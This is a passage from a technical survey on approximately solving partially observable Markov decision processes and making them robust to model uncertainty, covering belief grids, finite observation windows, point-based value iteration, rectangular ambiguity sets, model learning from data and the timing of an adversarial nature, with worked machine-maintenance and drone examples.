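The number of grid points is the binomial coefficient C(m + |S| − 1, |S| − 1). For m = 10, this is 11 points with two hidden states, 92,378 with ten, and about 20 million with twenty. With m fixed, the grid also becomes less accurate as the number of states grows. By the formula of Saldi and colleagues, the belief farthest from the grid is 0.05 away in total variation with two states and 0.25 with ten. Reducing the distance for ten states to 0.05 takes about 12.6 billion points.

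Saldi and colleagues prove that under the first set of conditions above, together with bounded continuous costs, compact actions and some control over how fast the state can spread out, the loss from using the grid policy goes to zero as the grid becomes finer. The theorem gives no rate. A rate usually requires a Lipschitz condition, meaning that the change in the belief kernel is at most a constant K times the change in the belief. If such a condition holds in Wasserstein distance, Kara and Yüksel bound the loss by

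2 K_r L / ( (1 − γ)² (1 − γK) )

where L is the largest distance between two beliefs that are rounded to the same point and K_r is the Lipschitz constant of the cost. The bound requires γK < 1. For the machine, with "good" and "bad" one unit apart, their formula for K gives 1.98, so the bound covers only discount factors below about 0.505. At γ = 0.9 the grid policy still converges to the optimum, but without a guaranteed speed.

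Recent work has extended grids to more problems. Demirci, Pradhan and Yüksel (2026), in *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information*, study a system that moves and emits signals in continuous time. They divide time into short steps, verify the first set of conditions for the resulting POMDP, and discretize its actions and beliefs. The resulting policy is nearly optimal for the original system if all the discretizations are fine enough, though again they give no convergence rate for the belief grid. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) uses a grid for long-run average rewards, where no algorithm works for all POMDPs. It covers models whose signals reveal the hidden state from time to time, and bounds the horizon needed for a given accuracy in terms of the number of states and the smallest positive probability.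 Its grid also preserves which states have positive probability, since rounding a small probability to zero could make a dangerous action look safe.

### A window of recent observations

The decision maker can keep a window of only the last N actions and N + 1 observations instead of rounding the belief. There are at most |Z|^(N+1) · |A|^N such windows, however many hidden states there are. Two possible actions and two possible observations give 2,048 windows for N = 5 and about 2.1 million for N = 10.

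Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, turn the windows into an MDP by replacing the decision maker's belief from N steps ago with one fixed belief. Updating this belief with the contents of a window gives an approximate current belief, which determines the rewards and transition probabilities. The approximation is good under filter stability, which here means that the starting belief hardly affects the current belief after N updates.

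Their test for it uses the Dobrushin coefficient δ of a kernel. For finite kernels, one takes two inputs, adds up the smaller of their two probabilities for each outcome, and then finds the pair of inputs with the smallest sum. The coefficient is 1 if the input makes no difference and 0 if two inputs never lead to the same outcome. If

κ = (1 − δ(P)) · (2 − δ(O)) < 1

where δ(P) is the smallest coefficient over all actions, then each step reduces the expected total variation distance between the two beliefs at least by the factor κ. The stand-in belief must give positive probability to everything that is possible. For costs between 0 and R, the bound in the Kara and Yüksel survey on the expected loss of the window policy then becomes

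4R κ^N / (1 − γ)²

The expectation is over what happens while the first window fills up. The error falls exponentially with N, but the number of windows grows exponentially. With κ = 0.8, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires N = 38. With two actions and two observations, that means about 10²³ windows. The 2020 paper also analyzes a version that matches each belief to the nearest window belief. This gives a smaller approximation error, but the main theorem requires a discount factor γ below 1/(4K + 1). The paper's general estimate of K is at least 1, so with that estimate γ must be below 0.2.

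The machine fails the test, since running it gives δ(P) = 0.1 and the alarm has δ(O) = 0.4, so κ = 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44. Yet the operators in the previous section who started from beliefs of 0.3 and 0.6 soon held nearly the same belief. The condition is sufficient for beliefs to converge but not necessary, and Kara and Yüksel also find cases where beliefs converge although it fails.

Oddly, noisier sensors pass the test more easily. In one example, the next state is a bounded function plus Gaussian noise, and the sensor output, which also has Gaussian noise, is rounded to one of two values. If the standard deviation of the state noise is 1.5 times the bound, any sensor passes. If it equals the bound, the standard deviation of the sensor noise must be at least 1.65 times the sensor's own bound. If it is half the bound, the sensor noise must be at least 20 times the sensor's bound. Noise helps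 because an informative signal can magnify a small difference between two beliefs. Suppose one operator is certain that the machine is bad and another puts the probability at 0.9. After a day of running and a silent alarm, the first is still certain, while the second's probability has fallen to 0.717. Very informative sensors can also produce filter stability, because they let every observer track the true state, but proofs of that kind usually give no rate.

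Much of the recent theory on learning window policies from experience uses an even stricter condition, in which the two beliefs must move closer together after every action and observation, not just on average. The two operators above violate it. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) assumes it to show that the gap between the optimal values of the POMDP and the window MDP shrinks exponentially with the window length. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) calls such guarantees seemingly hopeless without some kind of forgetting, because an important observation could lie arbitrarily far back. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) extends windows to games with several players. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) extends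 them to problems with constraints, where the window also affects which policies are feasible, and leaves continuous spaces and a weaker stability condition to future work.

### Point-based value iteration

Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced point-based value iteration in 2003. Unlike grids and windows, it keeps the piecewise linear form of the value function, but it stores at most one alpha-vector for each belief in a finite sample B. To update the vector at a belief b, the algorithm computes the next belief τ(b, a, z) for every action a and observation z, finds the stored vector that is best there, and combines these vectors into one per action using the formula for α given earlier. It then keeps the one that is best at b. Each stored vector applies to all beliefs, including those outside B, so the method needs no rounding.

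The error depends on how well B covers the beliefs that can occur. Suppose that α′ would be the best vector at a belief b′ outside the sample, and that the algorithm has kept α at the nearest sampled belief b. Since α is at least as good as α′ at b, using it at b′ loses at most

Σₛ (α′(s) − α(s)) · (b′(s) − b(s))

If rewards lie between R_min and R_max and every reachable belief is within ε of a sampled belief in the 1-norm, the loss from one update is at most (R_max − R_min) ε / (1 − γ). Over repeated updates, the losses add up to at most (R_max − R_min) ε / (1 − γ)².

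The general bound is often too loose to be useful. For the machine with γ = 0.9 and sampled beliefs 0.1 apart, it equals 20, the full range of conceivable returns. In the undiscounted four-day problem, however, sampling just three beliefs (0.1, 0.4 and 0.9) produces all three surviving vectors, which give the exact optimal value at every belief.

In practice, a bound computed for the specific problem is more informative. If the algorithm starts from a lower bound on the value, its vectors still give a lower bound as it runs. SARSOP, a widely used point-based solver, also maintains an upper bound. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the two bounds give the optimal value when they meet. If the solver stops before then, the gap between them at the initial belief bounds the remaining error.

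The number of hidden states remains an obstacle because every vector has one entry per state. *Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vectors with a finite set of neural networks and finds near-optimal solutions for POMDPs too large for existing offline solvers.

Both of SARSOP's bounds depend on the assumed P and O. If the machine's true chance of wear is 0.2 rather than the assumed 0.1, the true optimal value may lie outside the bounds, even if they are close together.

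## Where to put the model uncertainty

An operator who distrusts the assumed probabilities must specify which others are possible, either in the hidden model or in the belief MDP. An ambiguity set for the hidden model contains pairs of a transition kernel P and an observation kernel O. Each pair determines a belief kernel, so the set of pairs induces a set of belief kernels. For the belief MDP, the operator instead computes a single belief kernel η from the nominal model and guards against every kernel within some distance of it. The problem then no longer involves the hidden states and becomes a robust MDP whose visible state is a belief.

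With the second option, the existing theory of robust MDPs on continuous state spaces applies immediately, but a ball around η can be very different from the induced set.

### What robust MDPs on continuous spaces offer

Ambiguity sets on continuous spaces, like those on finite spaces, are often (s,a)-rectangular balls. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026), for example, lets nature pick any next-state distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the nominal one.

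The robust Bellman equation is harder to solve here than on a finite space. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, point out that a computer cannot store a set of distributions for each of uncountably many states. The usual remedy is to fit an approximate value function, but in the robust case this can diverge. Earlier methods ruled out divergence only by requiring either a small discount factor or that all the kernels in the set be very close together.

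Li and colleagues restrict the shape of the set instead. They start from a finite number of generating kernels, and at each state nature picks a weighted average of them. The method needs only simulated transitions from these kernels. It finds a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best achievable, apart from the error of the value approximation, and the number of samples grows as 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, because the same lower bound already holds for ordinary MDPs.

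In return, the theory requires a closed state space in finitely many dimensions, finitely many actions, continuous rewards between 0 and 1, and generating kernels that are weakly continuous in the state. The belief MDP of a finite POMDP meets all of these conditions. The simplex of beliefs is closed, the reward r̄ is linear in the belief and easy to rescale, and the belief kernel of a finite POMDP is always weak Feller. Sampling is easy too. One draws a hidden state from the belief, simulates one step of the hidden model, and updates the belief. (If the hidden state is continuous, the beliefs usually need infinitely many dimensions, and the theory no longer applies as it stands.)

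The last requirement is s-rectangularity, with beliefs as the states. Unlike the others, it is an assumption about which models are possible, and the machine example shows how strong that assumption is.

### A sensor of uncertain accuracy

Suppose the operator knows that the wear probability is 0.1 but is unsure of the alarm's accuracy. This is the probability that the alarm is right, and it is the same whether the machine is good or bad. The nominal accuracy is 0.8, and the true accuracy lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The operator again starts from P(bad) = 0.3 and runs the machine for a day, so the predicted probability that the machine is bad is 0.37, whatever the alarm's accuracy.

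| Accuracy | Chance of an alarm | P(bad) after an alarm | P(bad) after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.448 | 0.578 | 0.201 |
| 0.8 | 0.422 | 0.701 | 0.128 |
| 0.9 | 0.396 | 0.841 | 0.061 |

In an MDP with a visible state, a slightly different model often changes only the probabilities of the same next states, but in the belief MDP it changes the next states themselves. No belief appears twice in the table, so the total variation distance between any two of these kernels is 1, the largest possible value. The distance is also 1 between the kernels for accuracies 0.8 and 0.79. A total variation ball around the nominal kernel therefore contains none of the other sensors' kernels unless its radius is 1, in which case it contains every kernel.

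Relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is no better. It is infinite if a kernel gives positive probability to a belief that is impossible under the nominal kernel, so a ball of any finite radius contains only kernels that redistribute probability between the two beliefs 0.128 and 0.701. Since the wear probability is known, the next beliefs must average 0.37, and only the nominal probabilities give that average. So at the current belief, the nominal kernel is the only one in the ball that any sensor could produce.

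As *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) explains, divergences of this type compare two distributions point by point, so they become uninformative or undefined when the distributions hardly overlap. The Wasserstein distance still works because it measures how far probability has to move. With "good" and "bad" one unit apart, the distance from the nominal kernel is about 0.104 for accuracy 0.7, 0.110 for accuracy 0.9, and 0.011 for accuracy 0.79. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) bounds such distances for general hidden models.

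Continuous signals help only partly. If the sensor reports a number with Gaussian noise and there are two hidden states, the next belief can be anything between 0 and 1, so the kernels of different sensors overlap. But with three hidden states, one sensor's possible next beliefs form a curve inside the triangle of all beliefs. A different sensor usually produces a different curve, so the total variation distance between the two kernels is again 1.

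A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.111 contains the kernels for all accuracies from 0.7 to 0.9, at least at this belief. It also contains many other kernels, including one that raises both nominal next beliefs by 0.1, to 0.228 and 0.801. These average 0.47, which would require a wear probability of about 0.24. The operator wanted protection against a poor sensor, but the ball also guards against a machine that wears out more than twice as fast. The mismatch is even plainer after a repair. Repairs never fail, so P(bad) is 0 with every sensor, but a ball of the same size allows it to rise to 0.11.

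A modeler can reduce these excesses by letting the radius depend on the belief and the action. If the transition kernel is known, the modeler can also require each next-belief distribution to satisfy the averaging property. Both changes apply to one belief at a time, so the set stays rectangular.

### Averages that no sensor produces

Suppose we take the belief kernels for accuracies 0.7 and 0.9 as generating kernels in the method of Li and colleagues. Nature may then choose their equal average, under which P(bad) moves from 0.3 to

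- 0.061 with probability 0.302,
- 0.201 with probability 0.276,
- 0.578 with probability 0.224,
- 0.841 with probability 0.198.

A sensor with two signals allows at most two next beliefs, so no such sensor produces this kernel. The set of belief kernels induced by the uncertain sensor is therefore not convex, even though its possible accuracies form an interval.

The averaged kernel describes a different device, in which a coin toss decides each day whether the alarm has accuracy 0.7 or 0.9, and the operator sees the result. If the operator does not see it, the alarm has accuracy 0.8, and the next beliefs are 0.701 and 0.128. Averaging hidden models therefore differs from averaging their belief kernels. The set generated by the two kernels contains many kernels that no two-signal sensor produces, and it leaves out the kernel for every accuracy strictly between 0.7 and 0.9.

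Such gaps can make the worst case look too good. Suppose an alarm has accuracy 0.9, but someone may have wired it backwards, which would give it accuracy 0.1. If the operator knows the wiring, both versions are equally informative, since silence from one means the same as an alarm from the other. In both cases P(bad) moves from 0.3 to 0.841 with probability 0.396 and to 0.061 with probability 0.604. The two models have the same belief kernel, so a robust belief MDP built from them has no ambiguity. But an operator who does not know the wiring cannot tell whether an alarm makes the bad state more or less likely.

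A belief kernel gives the probabilities of the next beliefs but not the signals that lead to them. The robust belief MDP treats the belief as visible, so it assumes that the operator can always translate signals into correct beliefs, which requires knowing the model that nature chose. An ambiguity set on the belief kernel can therefore be too pessimistic because it contains impossible kernels, and too optimistic because it assumes knowledge the operator lacks.

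### A sensor that depends on what the operator thinks

Even a ball that contained only possible kernels at each belief would have another problem. To see it, we can ask what the hidden model rules out at a single belief b and action a. Suppose we would like the next belief to be β₁, …, βₖ with probabilities w₁, …, wₖ. Let m be the average of these beliefs, m(s′) = Σᵢ wᵢ βᵢ(s′), and choose a hidden model with k signals:

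P(s′ | s, a) = m(s′) for every s

O(i | s′, a) = wᵢ βᵢ(s′) / m(s′)

In states with m(s′) = 0, any signal probabilities will do. In the other states, the signal probabilities add up to 1 by the definition of m. Multiplying the predicted belief m(s′) by the probability of signal i in state s′ gives wᵢ βᵢ(s′), so signal i occurs with probability wᵢ and leads to the belief βᵢ.

So if P and O are unrestricted and there are enough signals, then for any finite list of next beliefs and any probabilities on them, some hidden model produces that list with those probabilities. If P is known, the same construction of O works whenever m equals the predicted belief b⁻, so the averaging property is the only restriction. At a single belief, we can hardly distinguish the belief kernel of a POMDP from an arbitrary kernel.

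What distinguishes it is how its behavior at different beliefs fits together. The joint probability of next state s′ and signal z is

Σₛ b(s) P(s′ | s, a) O(z | s′, a)

which is linear in b. The beliefs that are certain of one hidden state therefore determine this probability for all other beliefs. In the machine example, a single belief is enough. If P(bad) moves from 0.3 to 0.578 or 0.201, the alarm has accuracy 0.7 (or 0.3, if it is wired backwards). From P(bad) = 0.6 the next belief must then be 0.806 or 0.432.

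Rectangularity removes this connection. Nature may use accuracy 0.7 when P(bad) is 0.3 and accuracy 0.9 when it is 0.6, which makes the next belief either 0.941 or 0.165 in the second case. The sensor's accuracy then depends on the operator's belief, which is not true of any physical sensor. If two operators watch the same machine but one has missed some earlier alarms, the next alarm could be more accurate for one than for the other.

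For the uncertain accuracy, this freedom is harmless. Randomly reversing a quarter of the signals of a 0.9 sensor gives a 0.7 sensor, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The less accurate signal is a scrambled version of the more accurate one, and scrambling never helps an operator who knows the model. Nature therefore picks accuracy 0.7 at every belief, so the rectangular worst case equals the optimal value with a sensor known to have accuracy 0.7.

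The freedom does harm when different beliefs have different worst sensors. Suppose the alarm is one of two types:

- A nervous alarm always sounds when the machine is bad, and half the time when it is good.
- A sluggish alarm never sounds when the machine is good, and sounds half the time when it is bad.

An earlier test has left P(bad) at either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. The operator receives one signal, declares the machine good or bad, and earns 1 for being right.

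When the probability that the machine is bad is 0.3, the nervous alarm is useless. Even after it sounds, the machine is more likely to be good than bad, so the operator says "good" whether or not it sounds and is right with probability 0.7. The sluggish alarm raises this to 0.85, because it sounds only when the machine is bad. When the probability that the machine is bad is 0.7, the sluggish alarm is useless and the nervous one gives 0.85. A nature with rectangular choices therefore uses the nervous alarm at 0.3 and the sluggish one at 0.7, so the guarantee is 0.7, which the operator could get by ignoring the alarm.

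Now suppose nature must choose one type for both beliefs. An operator who doesn't know the type can say "bad" after every alarm and "good" after every silence. These answers are correct with probability 0.65 at one belief and 0.85 at the other, so they guarantee an average accuracy of 0.75 with either type. The rectangular model misses this guarantee because it allows a combination of sensors that cannot occur.

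### Why the Bellman equation needs rectangularity

Grand-Clément's theorem, mentioned in the first section, shows that it is impossible in general to keep the Bellman equation and drop the unrealistic assumption, and his 2026 notes also explain why. A robust Bellman equation works one state at a time, so two ambiguity sets that agree state by state give the same equation, even if they link the states differently. Grand-Clément calls the smallest s-rectangular set that contains a given set its s-rectangular extension. Solving the robust Bellman equation solves the problem for this extension, whatever set the modeler started with.

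The solution is still correct for the original set if a single kernel attains the minimum in every state. The kernel for 0.7 does this for the uncertain accuracy, but neither kernel does in the example with the two alarm types. Grand-Clément requires such a common minimizer for every possible assignment of linear objectives to the states and calls this requirement "simultaneous solvability". He proves that a closed set has this property exactly when its convex hull is s-rectangular. The central step is that, under simultaneous solvability, every linear function has the same minimum over the set as over its extension. No hyperplane can then separate the two, so their convex hulls coincide.

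A related theorem shows that, when there are at least two states and two actions, s-rectangular sets are the only closed convex sets that guarantee a policy optimal from every starting distribution, whatever the rewards and discount factor. One normally hopes to get such a policy from a belief MDP, in the form of a map from beliefs to actions that is optimal wherever the operator starts.

These proofs are for finite state spaces. Li and colleagues cite a similar result for continuous ones: if the solution of the Bellman equation equals the worst-case value for every policy, then some s-rectangular set gives an equivalent problem. All these theorems allow exceptions, such as the sensor of uncertain accuracy, for particular rewards, but each exception has to be established separately.

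Putting the ambiguity on the hidden kernels does not by itself avoid the difficulty. *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (2019) does this and then writes a Bellman equation over beliefs, in which nature minimizes at each belief. Its ambiguity set is rectangular in the hidden states and actions, or in a variant only in the hidden states. This differs from rectangularity over beliefs, because a kernel chosen for one hidden state affects every belief that gives this state positive probability. But the minimum at each belief lets nature choose new hidden kernels when the belief changes, so the links between beliefs are still lost. The advantage over a ball around η is that each choice at a single belief comes from a hidden model in the set.

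Some problems can be solved without the Bellman equation. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) studies MDPs with a visible state, a long-run average reward and a static nature. It uses learning policies whose total shortfall, compared with an optimal policy that knows the kernel, grows more slowly than time under every kernel in the set. Their average loss per step therefore tends to zero, so they are robustly optimal whatever the shape of the set. Such policies exist under weak communication, a condition that rules out irreversible mistakes in the long run. The paper also gives an example without weak communication in which every policy's shortfall grows in proportion to time.

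A policy that is optimal in the long run can still perform very poorly early on, because the learner has to keep exploring. Wang and Si therefore also construct a policy that follows the best plan for the worst model, continually tests whether the data fit that model, and starts learning only if they don't. Its expected total reward never falls more than a constant below what the robust average reward would add up to over the same period. This argument doesn't carry over to discounted rewards, where the effect of early mistakes doesn't vanish over time. A hidden state adds a further difficulty, because the learner has to act without knowing the system's current state.

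### Building the set from data

If the state is visible, it is natural to build a rectangular set from data. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to count how often each state and action led to each next state and put a confidence interval around each frequency. To be 95% sure that all the intervals are correct, one divides the permitted 5% error among them. The machine has two states and two actions, so there are eight intervals. If a good machine was run on 1,000 days in the log and went bad on 100 of them, the interval for the wear probability is roughly 0.074 to 0.126. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) combines such sets with a robust planner and can bound the worst-case performance in the unknown MDP after any number of observed transitions.

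The operator's log contains only actions and signals, so the operator can't count transitions between hidden states. Replacing the hidden states by beliefs doesn't help, because the operator has to compute the beliefs with some model. Suppose the operator assumes a signal accuracy of 0.8 when the true accuracy is 0.7. Starting from 0.3, the computed belief will move to 0.701 or 0.128 instead of the correct 0.578 or 0.201. Only the frequencies of these moves will differ from what the model predicts, so the averaging property fails, as it did with the wrong wear probability. The operator can tell from this failure that the model is wrong, but not which part of it is wrong.

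The same alarm frequency can have many explanations. An alarm that sounds 42.2% of the time could have accuracy 0.8 with 37% of machines bad, or accuracy 0.7 with 30.5% bad. Longer sequences often distinguish such explanations, but not always. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) constructs two POMDPs with different dynamics that produce the same distribution of signals under every sequence of actions.

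Their system has three positions in a row. "Float" moves it at random and always gives the signal 0. "Reset" returns it to the left end, and "sense" leaves it where it is. Both give the signal 1 if the system was at the left end and 0 otherwise, so the middle and the right end look the same. In the first model, floating from the left end leads to the middle with probability 0.5 and to the right end with probability 0.1. We apply their transformation and match the labels to get the second model, where these probabilities are 0.526 and 0.074. The probability of floating from the middle back to the left end also changes, from 0.5 to 0.475, which compensates for the first change and hides it.

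If rewards depend only on signals and actions, every policy earns the same in both models. The difference between the models matters if the reward depends on the hidden position. For example, a system that floats forever spends 34.5% of its time at the right end in the first model and 32.6% in the second, so if being there earns 1, the average reward differs between the models. No amount of data can show which model is right, so the ambiguity set has to keep both.

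Additional knowledge can remove some of the ambiguity. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that if the analyst knows the number of hidden states and the initial belief, two periods of data identify the hidden dynamics under a mild condition. The model as a whole still cannot be identified in general. Shaw and colleagues assume neither is known. Their method recovers the dynamics up to groups of states that give the same signals, given unlimited data collected with random actions and conditions on the rank of certain matrices. States are grouped using only the actions that have an invertible transition matrix.

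The operator can build a confidence set even without identification. The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the recorded signals, given the recorded actions. The operator can calculate it without knowing the hidden states by summing over all their possible sequences. Suppose the operator has a list of M candidate models that includes the true one. The likelihood of any other model divided by that of the true one is at most 1 on average, so this ratio exceeds M/δ with probability at most δ/M. The operator can therefore discard every candidate whose log-likelihood is more than log(M/δ) below the best, and the true model will survive with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, the cutoff is about 9.9.

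This set is valid under weak conditions, but it may be large. It keeps both of Shaw and colleagues' models forever, for instance. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, determine when it must shrink. For the case where there are at least as many signals as hidden states, they assume that

- different probability distributions over the hidden states always lead to different distributions of the next signal,
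- the transition matrix of every action is invertible,
- the policy that collects the data chooses every action with some minimum probability after every signal,
- under this policy, the hidden state settles into a long-run distribution that gives every state positive probability.

Let n be the length of the log. If n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model whose log-likelihood is at most G below that of the true model has nearly the right kernels. After a suitable relabeling of the hidden states, the absolute errors in O add up to at most C√(H/n), and so do those in P for each action, with a different constant C. Here

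H = G + 2d log(2|Z|n) + 2 log(4/δ) + 2

and d is the number of free parameters, which is 7 for a machine with two states, two actions and two signals. For a model exactly as likely as the true one (G = 0) and δ = 0.05, the factor √(H/n) is about 0.13 after 10,000 days and 0.015 after a million.

Turning these figures into error bounds requires knowing C, which depends on properties of the unknown true model. One of these properties is how well the signals separate the hidden states, as measured by the smallest singular value of the observation matrix. For an alarm with accuracy q above 0.5, this value is 2q − 1. As accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the value falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and C grows.

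The machine also violates the assumption that transition matrices are invertible, because a repair that always works leads to the same state from "good" and from "bad". A repair that occasionally fails would satisfy the assumption, and Zhang and colleagues also have a weaker condition on all actions taken together.

The relabeling matters in practice because data alone cannot identify which of two hidden states is "bad". If the reward depends on the label, the operator needs outside knowledge, such as that the alarm sounds more often when the machine is bad.

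With more hidden states than signals, one signal can never separate all distributions over the states, but a sequence of signals may. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for this case, which they believe is the first for a finite amount of data. The bound requires that some action sequences make the states distinguishable, that each state has its own signal distribution (which is not true in Shaw and colleagues' example), and that past signals carry enough information about the current state. Without the last condition, some models with |S| hidden states need a number of observations that grows exponentially in |S|, even for an accuracy of about 1/|S|. These results fit the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes the field as concentrating on special classes of POMDPs where the signals contain enough information about the hidden state.

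Computing the most likely model is a separate problem. In experiments by Shaw and colleagues, expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm for this problem, consistently produced models that predicted the signals correctly but had the wrong matrices.

Even a small likelihood set is not rectangular. A change in the assumed wear probability can make up for a change in the assumed accuracy, so the set contains some combinations of the two and excludes others. Wang and Si give confidence regions of this kind as a leading example of non-rectangular sets. To use a Bellman equation, one has to enlarge the set to a rectangular one, which brings back combinations that the data had ruled out.

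If the list of candidate models is finite and one can evaluate a policy under each model separately, the enlargement is unnecessary. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) takes this approach, which gives a valid worst-case bound if the true model is on the list. If the operator first uses the likelihood cutoff to remove candidates, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and does not require rectangularity.

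## What the adversary may change and see

To define a worst case, the modeler has to specify an ambiguity set of possible hidden kernels, whether nature may switch models during a run, whether it picks before or after the decision maker acts, and what it observes. Bovy and colleagues proved that two robust POMDPs can have different optimal values even if they differ only in when nature picks, or only in whether its choice is permanent. These assumptions are part of the problem statement, so an analyst should settle them before computing anything.

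### When a choice becomes permanent

Bovy and colleagues describe the ambiguity set using variables, such as the probability of wear or the accuracy of an alarm. An assignment gives every variable a value and so determines all the probabilities in the model. A variable may appear in several places, so the modeler can link probabilities in any way. An (s,a)-rectangular set is the special case in which each variable affects only one state-action pair and nature can set the variables of different pairs independently.

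At every step nature assigns a value to each variable. "Stickiness" determines which of these values stay fixed for the rest of the run. Formally, it is a function

stick(v, z, a) ∈ {0, 1}

of a variable v, nature's current observation z and the decision maker's action a. If the function equals 1 and v is still free, then the value that nature gives v at this step becomes permanent, and all its later assignments must agree with it. A function that is always 0 (zero stickiness) gives dynamic uncertainty, and one that is always 1 (full stickiness) gives static uncertainty.

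Bovy and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with a delivery drone that has only estimates of its own location and may drift off course:

- A dented blade causes drift with an unknown but constant probability, which calls for full stickiness.
- Wind changes over time and nobody can predict it exactly, which calls for zero stickiness.
- A city plans to install monitors in its no-fly zones and tries out several placements first. The chance of detection can change during the trial but not after the city has settled on a placement. This calls for partial stickiness, with a function that equals 1 once nature observes the drone in a no-fly zone.

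Since the function depends on the variable, one model can contain both a dented blade and wind.

### An example where permanence matters

To show that stickiness affects the value, Bovy and colleagues use a small (s,a)-rectangular problem with a single payment at the end. The decision maker first receives one of two equally likely signals, which we can call blue and red. After blue, the hidden state is X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. After red, it is certainly Y. The system then makes another hidden move:

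- From X, it moves with probability p to a state where action a earns 200, and otherwise to a state where action b earns 100.
- From Y, it moves with probability q to a state where action b earns 200, and otherwise to a state where action a earns 100.

The other action earns nothing in each case. The decision maker knows only the signal when choosing between a and b, and nature sets p and q anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.

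After blue, the main danger is an unfavorable p. Playing a with probability 1/3 removes this danger because it makes the expected reward from X the same for every p. There is still a small chance of Y, so the blue branch contributes 31.67 + 5q to the expected reward. After red, playing a with probability 2/3 removes the dependence on q, and the red branch contributes 33.33.

If nature may choose q after seeing the signal, it picks 0.1 after blue, and the total is 65.5. The decision maker can't improve on this. But if nature must fix q at the start, the decision maker can hedge by playing a with probability 0.7 after red. The red branch then contributes 35 − 5q, which offsets the 5q from the blue branch, so the total is 66⅔ for every p and q. No policy can guarantee more, because every policy earns 66⅔ on average when p = q = 1/3.

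The hedging policy works only if q is the same after both signals. If nature can change q after seeing the signal, it picks q = 0.1 after blue and q = 0.9 after red, and the hedging policy guarantees only 62.67. The more cautious policy guarantees 65.5 in both cases.

The difference comes from nature choosing after the signal instead of before it. It can't come from nature choosing differently on two visits to the same hidden state, because no hidden state occurs twice in a run of this example. The two alarm types in the previous section had the same effect, where letting nature pick the alarm after an earlier test lowered the guarantee from 0.75 to 0.7.

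### Why memory makes the difference

Static and dynamic uncertainty give the same optimal value when states are visible and the uncertainty sets are (s,a)-rectangular, but the first section's argument for this relies on memoryless policies. Bovy and colleagues point out that this argument fails for hidden states, where good policies generally use memory. In the example, the decision maker's behavior in the hidden state Y depends on the preceding signal, so the most harmful q can depend on it too.

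Treating each history as a visible state, in an attempt to recover the old result, makes memory unnecessary. But if nature is static, it also destroys rectangularity, because a single value of q then governs the transitions after two different histories.

The value under partial stickiness lies between those for zero and full stickiness. In a longer version of the example, where some runs go through a second uncertain move, Bovy and colleagues find values of about 70.85 with zero stickiness and 74.03 with full stickiness. They get 71.90 with an intermediate rule, under which a variable becomes permanent as soon as it may have influenced a transition, judging by what nature observes. Suilen (2026) notes in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that zero stickiness always gives a conservative lower bound. An analyst who can't tell whether a disturbance is constant can therefore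 assume that it changes, though the resulting guarantee is weaker.

### Before or after the action

In a max-min problem, nature always knows the decision maker's policy. If the policy is randomized, it also matters whether nature sees the action drawn before making its own choice. Bovy and colleagues say that the decision maker moves first if nature sees the action, and that nature moves first if it doesn't. Simultaneous moves are equivalent to nature moving first, because the decision maker never observes nature's choice.

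In one example, the agent makes a single decision. Action a earns 300 with probability p and action b earns 300 with probability 1 − p, where nature, the adversary, chooses p between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action first, it picks p = 0.1 after a and p = 0.9 after b, so every policy earns 30 on average. If nature has to choose first, tossing a fair coin between the actions earns 150 on average, whatever p is.

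Hidden states don't cause the gap, because this example is fully observed. The example isn't (s,a)-rectangular, since both actions depend on the same p. Bovy and colleagues call it non-rectangular, but it meets the first section's definition of s-rectangularity because only one state has uncertain transitions. The s-rectangular Bellman equation in that section assumes that nature moves first, responding to the distribution over actions and not to the action itself. An analyst who uses that equation for an adversary that reacts to the action would report a guarantee of 150, when the true guarantee is 30.

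If nature may change its choice at every step and its choices for different actions are independent, the order does not matter, because nature can prepare the most harmful response to each action in advance. With a static nature, the order can still matter. An example in the appendix of Bovy and colleagues shows this for an "a-rectangular" ambiguity set, where choices for different actions are independent but the same action in different states may share a variable.

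In this example, starting with action *a* earns 300 with probability p. Starting with action *b* earns 100 with probability 0.5 − q, earns nothing with probability q, and leads to a second decision with the remaining probability of 0.5. In that second decision, *a* earns 100 with probability 1 − p and *b* earns 100 with probability q. Nature picks p between 0.1 and 0.4 and q up to 0.4, and it sets q = 0.4 to make starting with *b* as bad as possible. Starting with *a* is then worth 300p, and starting with *b* and continuing with *a* is worth 60 − 50p.

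If nature must fix p before the first action, the decision maker should take action a first with probability 1/7. The expected reward is then 51 3/7 for every p. If nature instead fixes p permanently after seeing the first action, it picks 0.1 after a and 0.4 after b. The best policy now always starts with b, and the value drops to 40.

### What nature observes
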